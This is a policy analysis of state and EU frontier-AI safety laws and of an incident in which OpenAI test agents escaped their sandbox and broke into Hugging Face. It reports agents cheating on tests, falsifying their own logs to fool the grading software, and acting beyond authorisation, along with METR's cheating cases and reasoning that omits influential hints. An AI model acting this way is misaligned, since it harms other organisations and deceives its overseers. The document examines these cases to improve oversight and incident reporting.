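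The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The framework requires them for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project says that rating is enough by itself to trigger the requirement. OpenAI says the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. That phrase comes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

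If the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on the reading and on what the model could do:

| | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI's reading | No breach | Breach |

OpenAI therefore has to be right about both the wording and the model. To assess the model, it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for doubt, but it does not settle whether a model can work unaided for as long as OpenAI's definition requires.

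OpenAI explained its unclear promise in the same document that announced the release, when it had an obvious incentive to choose the reading that permitted the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule first. A court might treat the narrower reading as a material change to the framework, which OpenAI would have had to publish and justify as such. Good faith may not be a defence, because SB 53 allows it for misleading statements but doesn't mention it for breaking a framework.

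The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such secrecy is normal and protects companies from publicity over weak complaints, but it also left other developers not knowing how the state interprets an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If SB 53 applied the same rule to frameworks, companies would have good reason to remove ambiguities before a release.

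The episode counts in favour of disclosure. The Midas Project could make its complaint within days because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report. It is less clear how much credit the law deserves. SB 53 added the possibility of a penalty, but according to its findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on published frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The measures differ mainly in how quickly companies must report incidents and whether an outsider examines the companies.

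| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

New York requires developers to report an incident within three days, compared with fifteen in California. Engineers may know little by then except that a model did something it should not have, so first reports will probably contain few details. An early report can still let the state alert others who are exposed, and the company can supply the details later. New York's deadline will probably speed up reporting in California too, because a company that has already told New York about an incident gains little by waiting until the fifteenth day to tell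 California.

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York has opened registration for large frontier developers, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The attorney general enforces the law, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services supervises the companies. Registration gives officials a list of the companies they expect filings from. New York City never had such a list for employers that use hiring software. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in a state with few specialists would then see more than their own companies' filings, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

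Illinois's audit requirement is the biggest addition. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. An auditor inside OpenAI could have established which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex had, but would not have settled the argument about the framework's wording. California's legislators had planned audits from 2030 but dropped them while narrowing SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028.

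A vague framework makes an audit less demanding, because an auditor could confirm that a company applied "appropriate safeguards" without learning whether they were any good. Illinois's audits would be more useful if companies also had to make measurable commitments.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. In California this covers incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services must first approve the federal standard, and a company that chooses to follow it and then breaches it also breaks state law. This would spare companies from reporting the same incident several times, and the state could still act against a company that reported nothing.

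### How well companies have complied

California's first official figures are due in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise the incident reports it has reviewed, and the attorney general will do the same for reports from employees. Neither summary will name companies. A low number of incident reports could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to report incidents, or that the law did not cover what happened.

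The third explanation is a serious possibility. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the reporting threshold, including the one in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office also points out that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that volunteered it. These statements concern what the reporting rule covers, so they are not evidence that companies are breaking it.

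Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), republished from the news site CalMatters, quotes Andrew Doris of the advocacy group Secure AI Project as saying that SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". His group sponsors Bauer-Kahan's bill to strengthen the law, but his assessment is hard to dispute on the evidence so far. The leading companies were already doing most of what anyone can check under SB 53, such as posting a framework. Outsiders can't tell whether the confidential summaries arrived on time or contained anything useful.

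### Choices left to the state

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early decisions about how to implement the law will shape its results for years. They highlight decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine whom the law covers. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department can only advise, because legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation considers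 this tolerable in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend the law when necessary. Congress may need years to update a statute even when everyone agrees that it should, so the group wants any federal version to let an agency change the definitions. California's proposal to amend SB 53 before the law's first anniversary supports the group's point about the state.

Companies mostly decide how detailed their frameworks are, but the attorney general could influence this by publicly stating how the office interprets unclear commitments. This would require few resources, and companies would learn what to fix.

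The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. It could sort them by first asking whether the danger is continuing. A model that still has access to someone else's network needs attention within the hour, while a flaw that the company has already repaired can wait for a specialist. The office has begun to bring in specialists, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' report.

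### Proposals since August 2026

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, which the company had not supported until after Newsom signed it. After the Hugging Face attack by models OpenAI was still testing, it wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that escaped and only used a stranger's computers to run copies of itself might not qualify.

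A journalist at Business Insider questioned OpenAI's motives, suggesting that the company could advertise its unreleased models' capabilities while taking credit for restraint. Calvin, who had criticised the company over GPT-5.3-Codex, nevertheless welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to many policymakers. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session and did not say whether it would monitor models in training without a law.

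On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. New York City's hiring law provided no official list, so each employer had to find its own auditor. California's registry should make it easier to find a competent auditor, but it does not give frontier developers a reason to hire one. On 18 November Newsom called for mandatory third-party oversight, which would give them a reason. He also called for baseline safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Some of these measures were in the bill he vetoed in 2024, though he has said the veto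 was right at the time.

Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, on 7 December, the first day of the new session. It would rewrite much of SB 53.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | One |
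| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside scrutiny | The company discloses how far it involved evaluators | The state assigns evaluators who work inside the company |
| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can suspend a model's training, use or release |

The new test for large developers would cover a start-up that spends billions on research and sells almost nothing. It would be harder to check than revenue, because a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and computers count as frontier research. The Department of Technology has a duty to favour definitions that outsiders can verify, which is a reason to keep a revenue test alongside the new one.

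The embedded evaluators would do most to make SB 53 enforceable. They could see in real time whether a company was following its framework, and because the state would assign them, the company could not choose the most lenient. They might grow too close to the staff they work beside, a familiar problem for bank supervisors, but rotating them would help. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the bill "vitally needed", according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Mowshowitz's line-by-line commentary, *RTFB* (2026), strongly endorses it on the assumption that legislators will fix its technical faults.

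Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 goes much further. Developers would have to publish independently verified monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers. Because this duty is precise, a false figure would be easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard. The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services, which has yet to publish its first summary of incidents, slow leading AI companies by limiting computing power for frontier research and delaying the use of new models to automate AI research. Mowshowitz supports this as well but writes that he would not have a year ago, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

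Wiener supports amending his law and wants it to cover more companies. Newsom planned an executive order in December to start the administrative work before any bill passes. He leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign AB 1 and SB 27. Congress could override parts of these bills if it adopts the draft federal law on AI development.

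## A breach that the reporting rules did not catch

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California's duty to report critical safety incidents had been in force for more than six months, but the state office that receives the reports concluded that the break-in did not have to be reported. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the two companies and from three outside researchers who worked on terms agreed with OpenAI.

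### What happened

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI had tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents. To measure it accurately, the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models "were told to hack", but nobody told them to break into another company's servers.

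Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

| 2026 | Event |
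|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage inside OpenAI. Staff open a security investigation, pause some tests and then restart them. |
| 8–13 July | Agents in the new tests coordinate with one another and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke into its systems, without knowing whose it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
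| 10 August | A California official tells a legislative hearing that the incident fell below the reporting threshold |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports |

Hugging Face had itself contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

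Other companies had similar incidents. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Meta disclosed that its agents had also acted without authorisation. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that both companies' AI systems had reached outside organisations' live systems. In May the research organisation METR had documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

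Outsiders uncovered two more incidents at OpenAI. Reuters reported that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Independent security researchers said that its agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, that month. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

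California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, but only California's law was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to the Hugging Face attack and finds that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm.

| What a developer must report | What happened | Reportable? |
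|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No known injury, limited financial loss | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but no known injury followed | No |
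| Deception of the developer by a model, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Unclear |

The fourth category has three elements, and an incident must meet them all.

The relevant reporting rule applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records. That makes deception easier to argue, but in the cases the researchers saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the software that marked the test, not the people running it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that marking software is not "monitoring".

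The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests in reporting that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company, so they consider this requirement arguably met.

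The hardest element to establish is materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction is alarming, but Arnold and Llerena think the attack fell far short of the harm the statute counts as a catastrophe. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more consequential, so it is hard to say when an increase in risk becomes material.

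Combining the elements makes the category much narrower than each one suggests. Suppose a company's lawyer puts the chance that a court would find deception at 70%, the right setting at 80% and increased catastrophic risk at 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that the company had to report is:

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.168, or about 17%

The lawyer could honestly advise the company not to report, even though two of the three elements are probably present. Officials would then never receive the facts they need to judge whether the lawyer was right. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires companies to establish deception and increased risk before they report, although a report is supposed to help officials find out about both.

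The state might have learned little even from a mandatory report, because the state laws require hardly more than the incident's date and a short summary. OpenAI's voluntary post-mortem was 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### California's defence of a narrow rule

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that legislators did not intend SB 53 to cover all security incidents at AI companies.

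The office has good reason to want a narrow rule. AI companies deal with phishing emails and stolen passwords like any other business, and a small team that received a report on each would have little time for the dangerous incidents. But legislators could require an AI company to report when its own models attack someone else, as happened in July, without changing the rules for attacks on the company itself.

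State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that the stronger bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated", though only the legislature can change its definitions.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. Under SB 53, he can sue a large developer for failing to report an incident, and also for breaking its own safety framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Older laws on hacking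 and consumer protection may therefore reveal more of the facts than the state's AI law has.

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one reason for companies to stay silent.

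The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that exposed personal data might qualify on that last ground, even if no one was injured. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers.

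OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems or the German website, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret its duty narrowly, because the Hugging Face attack was the most serious of its known incidents. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, and OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for each omission. But the AI Office depended on outsiders to find both incidents.

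OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient, so it sent both companies its formal requests. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers those incidents.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes some research and testing. The table shows its wording alongside the arguments on each side.

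| Wording | Argument that the Act does not apply | Argument that it does |
|---|---|---|
| No application to testing of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" | OpenAI never released the prototype | GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and using a model internally may count as placing it there |
| "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion" | This means planned trials, and OpenAI planned a closed test | The agents acted on another company's live systems |
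| No application to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | The prototype was a research model | A company that sells models may also use the results to develop its products |

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Küsters, a digital policy specialist, reaches a similar conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* and adds that the reporting duty applies to models on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release.

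The European Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and that incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such escapes.

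Scannell's reading fits the Act's text better in the case of the prototype. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended to run such a trial here. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incident, argues that the Act covers some models that never leave the company. A company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU, so a model that helps its employees write code might be covered. But the paper also argues that the Act does not cover research and testing before a system is put into service. On that view, the prototype would be covered only if OpenAI was already using it for other work.

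The case for applying the EU AI Act is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that the model was a released product, available in Europe, whose maker had a duty to report serious incidents. The Act's recital on research also supports applying it, because under that recital the Act covers AI systems used to carry out research unless they were developed solely for science.

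This argument depends on OpenAI having included a released model in its test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A company that ran the same test only on unreleased models could cause the same damage and have a much better argument for not reporting it.

### An outside inquiry on agreed terms

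OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. They published 91 pages and praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders so early.

The agreement limited what they could find out. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last seven days.

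| Question | What the terms allowed |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do in the week of the attack? | Full examination |
| What did OpenAI know in May, and how did it respond? | Outside the dates |
| Did OpenAI have adequate safeguards? | Excluded |
| How far did the security breach extend? | Excluded |
| Did OpenAI investigate properly and fix the causes? | Excluded |
| How did training lead to this behaviour? | Excluded |
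| Would the prototype do it again? | No access to run the model; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |

The researchers could therefore describe the agents' conduct in detail, but not the company's. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have carried on as usual despite "red flags", and that the report did not discuss OpenAI's organisational failures. The researchers had agreed not to examine such failures, so their omission from the report is not evidence for or against OpenAI.

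OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and the report marks that gap. The researchers state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the gaps marked in the report.

The records also limited the investigation. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' relevant activity in the main week, and agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. There was far too much material for the researchers to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

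Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded OpenAI's internal messages from May. The three researchers could only request more data, and OpenAI could refuse.

### What a better rule would cover

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much officials can learn about risk from an incident. Companies would report events that were unexpected, that showed advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposed failures of safety or security. They would report theft of a model and loss of control even if nobody was harmed.

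Such a rule could have produced a report before the attack. The state deadlines run from discovery, and accounts differ on when OpenAI discovered the problem. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Küsters, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff, writes that OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' coordination and that the outage revealed it about two months later. Both accounts could be right if staff noticed something odd in May but did not understand it.

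| Date of discovery | Due within 15 days (California) | Due within 72 hours (New York, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May at the latest | 15 June | 3 June |
| 5 July, when the security investigation began | 20 July | 8 July |

The attack on Hugging Face was under way by 11 July. Under a broader definition, three of the four deadlines would have fallen before then. A report would not have stopped the tests by itself, but an official who had read one could have asked OpenAI why it was safe to restart them.

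The rule would also have to cover unreleased models. Companies usually have their most capable models in house before releasing them, and may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did here. As Küsters proposes, the European Commission could use guidance or the Code of Practice to explain how companies should report incidents from testing before release. That would help companies that want to comply, but guidance cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2 excludes.

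Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to update the definitions without waiting for legislators, and to demand more details after a serious incident. They also want minimum standards for testing. A company that has to report only what its own tests reveal can avoid reporting by testing less.

The main objection to a broader rule is that officials could receive more reports than they can handle. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. An incident like that does not need to be reported to an emergency office within 15 days.

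To address this, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a short notice first and a full account after they have dealt with the problem. Companies could also group less urgent incidents into periodic reports, with identifying details removed. The most severe cases would still need a rapid report.

Once a company knows that something has gone wrong, sending a short notice costs little compared with the monitoring OpenAI has asked California to require. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warns that such monitoring could protect established companies from smaller competitors.

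The word "unexpected" would cause more trouble. After July 2026, a company could claim that it expected its agents to try to escape, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise. It is much easier to establish from records whether an agent entered a computer system without permission. California could require a report within days whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without authorisation. Incidents that stay inside the company could go into the confidential summary of internal risks that large developers already send the state.

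## What an inspector can establish about a model

With a better reporting rule, officials would learn sooner that something had gone wrong with a model, but they would still have to find out what the model did and whether the company's account was true. Even when a company cooperates, an inspector may have too few cases to test or may be testing a different model from the one customers use.

### What each kind of access can confirm

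*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor enter inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which also shows the model's parameters and intermediate computations. Auditors may also get documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also call for access to training processes, governance records and staff.

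The table applies these kinds of access to claims that companies might make under the laws on hiring software and frontier models.

| Access | What it can confirm | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The technical file covers every required heading | Whether its contents are true |
| Totals of decisions by group | The company calculated its selection rates and impact ratios correctly | Why the rates differ, and whether the totals are complete |
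| Black-box queries | The program is as accurate as the file states, and changing a name does not change the score | How it treats kinds of input that nobody tried |
| White-box access | The model has the stated size and design | Why a complex model gave a particular score |
| Training records | Where the data came from, how much computation training took, and which tests the developer left out of the file | Anything the developer deleted or never recorded |
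| Staff interviews | Recruiters read each CV, or engineers followed the safety framework | Whether people remember correctly and answer honestly |

Even aggregate figures about a model's decisions can support a legal case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to look for fraud in childcare allowances. According to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), the institute had only tables comparing the algorithm's past decisions about men and women. It could not query the model or see the data behind individual decisions, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

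An outside regulator usually starts with black-box access, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out, and needs the company's cooperation to get more. A company that uses a supplier's model has the logs and prompts but not the model's parameters or training data. The AI Office can demand full access to a general-purpose model, but the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not run the main model.

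### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose CandidateRank, the fictional hiring program, wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women. An inspector who tests only a few CVs could easily miss the difference or find one that is due to chance. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two error rates and d is the difference between them. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the inspector an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula rearranges one in *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing medical risk models. For CandidateRank:

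n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 0.05² = 686

The inspector therefore needs 686 qualified men and 686 qualified women. Smaller differences require far more:

| Error rates | Difference | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 686 |
| 10% and 12.5% | 2.5 points | 2,505 |
| 10% and 11% | 1 point | 14,736 |

Someone also has to decide which candidates were qualified, and the inspector can't rely on the recruiters whose choices trained the program. If 40% of applicants are qualified, independent experts must read 3,430 CVs to find enough qualified men and women. At five minutes each, that takes 286 hours, or about seven working weeks for one person.

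Small groups are even harder to test. If a minority makes up 4% of applicants, the inspector would need about 43,000 applications to find 686 qualified members, which would take three and a half years at an employer that receives 1,000 a month. Subgroups in real data can be much smaller than 686. In the medical benchmark in *KAISEN*, the median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. With an average error rate of 12.5%, an inspector could reliably detect only differences of at least 7.5 percentage points with groups of 308, and at least 24 points with groups of 30.

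*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that even if no one in a very small group is successful, this may prove nothing. A program that rejects 70% of applicants regardless of group will reject every member of a group of eight about 6% of the time.

An audit that uses a small sample can also misidentify which group a model disadvantages. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicted which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend. When the true difference between Black and white people was 7 percentage points, the model appeared to disadvantage the wrong group in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 and a quarter of samples of 500. They found such reversals highly unlikely when a model was strongly biased, so a modest sample can still detect the most biased models.

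A company shouldn't pass an audit just because the auditor found no significant difference between groups, since testing few people makes that result more likely. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a better test. Anterior, whose software helps decide whether to approve medical treatment, set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and checked whether the whole range of plausible differences in error rates fell within it. The measured differences were 1 point or less, though the range for race was much wider because the data included fewer non-white patients. If a law required this test, a company with too little data would fail and so have a reason to collect more. Small developers would need longer to comply, or would have to pool their data.

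An inspector who repeats a test may also get a slightly different result from the same model, because computers can round numbers differently. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits under different numerical settings. The pass or fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the sample was too small to settle it, but in none of the 43 clearer cases. Technical files should therefore record the settings, and a narrow pass is worth rechecking.

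### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

US lenders must give refused applicants reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored", and may not omit a principal reason, according to the official commentary quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). The paper explains that a lender could otherwise give a harmless reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic such as race.

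With a complex model, lenders need a separate method to calculate the reasons for a decision. One common method, LIME, makes thousands of altered copies of an application, scores them and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, swaps the applicant's details for other people's in different combinations and averages how far each swap moves the score.

These methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they had encountered this in their daily work. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on German credit data, among other examples, and found that they sometimes differed on whether a detail raised or lowered the score, or by how much. They broadly agreed on some important details, including the length and size of the loan. An inspector can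 have more confidence in a reason that several methods give, although they could all be wrong.

One method can also produce two different reasons for the same refusal, depending on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose a model subtracts 4 points for every €1,000 of debt and adds 10 points for every year in the current job. It refuses an applicant who owes €20,000 and has been in their job for one year.

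| Comparison | Points lost through debt | Points lost through short employment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved applicant: €8,000 of debt, four years in the job | 48 | 30 | Debt |
| Applicant just above the cut-off: €17,000 of debt, five years in the job | 12 | 40 | Short employment |

Both calculations are correct, but they give the applicant different advice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) also points out that even when the contributions in a SHAP-style calculation add up exactly, the lender may have chosen the wrong comparison. A regulator could require lenders to choose the comparison in advance, record it in the technical file and use it for every applicant. Lenders could then no longer pick the more convenient reason after each refusal.

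A company can also deliberately use explanations to conceal discrimination. LIME and SHAP test the model on invented applications, some of them implausible, such as one from a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes earlier research showing that a company can exploit this by building a model that applies a harmless rule to implausible applications and a biased rule to real ones. The explanations then describe only the harmless rule.

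An inspector can check the reasons given in refusal letters by rerunning real applications with one fact changed, as in the South Korean lending example. The inspector could pick 200 refusals at random and, in each, replace the fact given as the main reason with a typical value for an approved applicant. If the score barely changes in most cases, the letters are wrong, whichever method produced them. The inspector could then change details that the letters never mention, such as a postcode, and see whether the score changes more. Both tests need only black-box access and the original applications.

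### What a reasoning model leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can be an incomplete explanation of the answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested its accuracy by slipping hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

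*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose parameters are mostly public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Across models, the reasoning acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced answers. This share depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size. The measurement is uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A legal standard such as "90% accurate reasoning" would mean little unless it specified how to measure accuracy.

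Applicants usually see only a model's final answer, which reveals less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a hint. The hint was missing from the answer in more than half of them, but from both the answer and the reasoning in only 11.8%. An inspector therefore needs the full reasoning, which the lender may not have because some developers show their customers only a summary.

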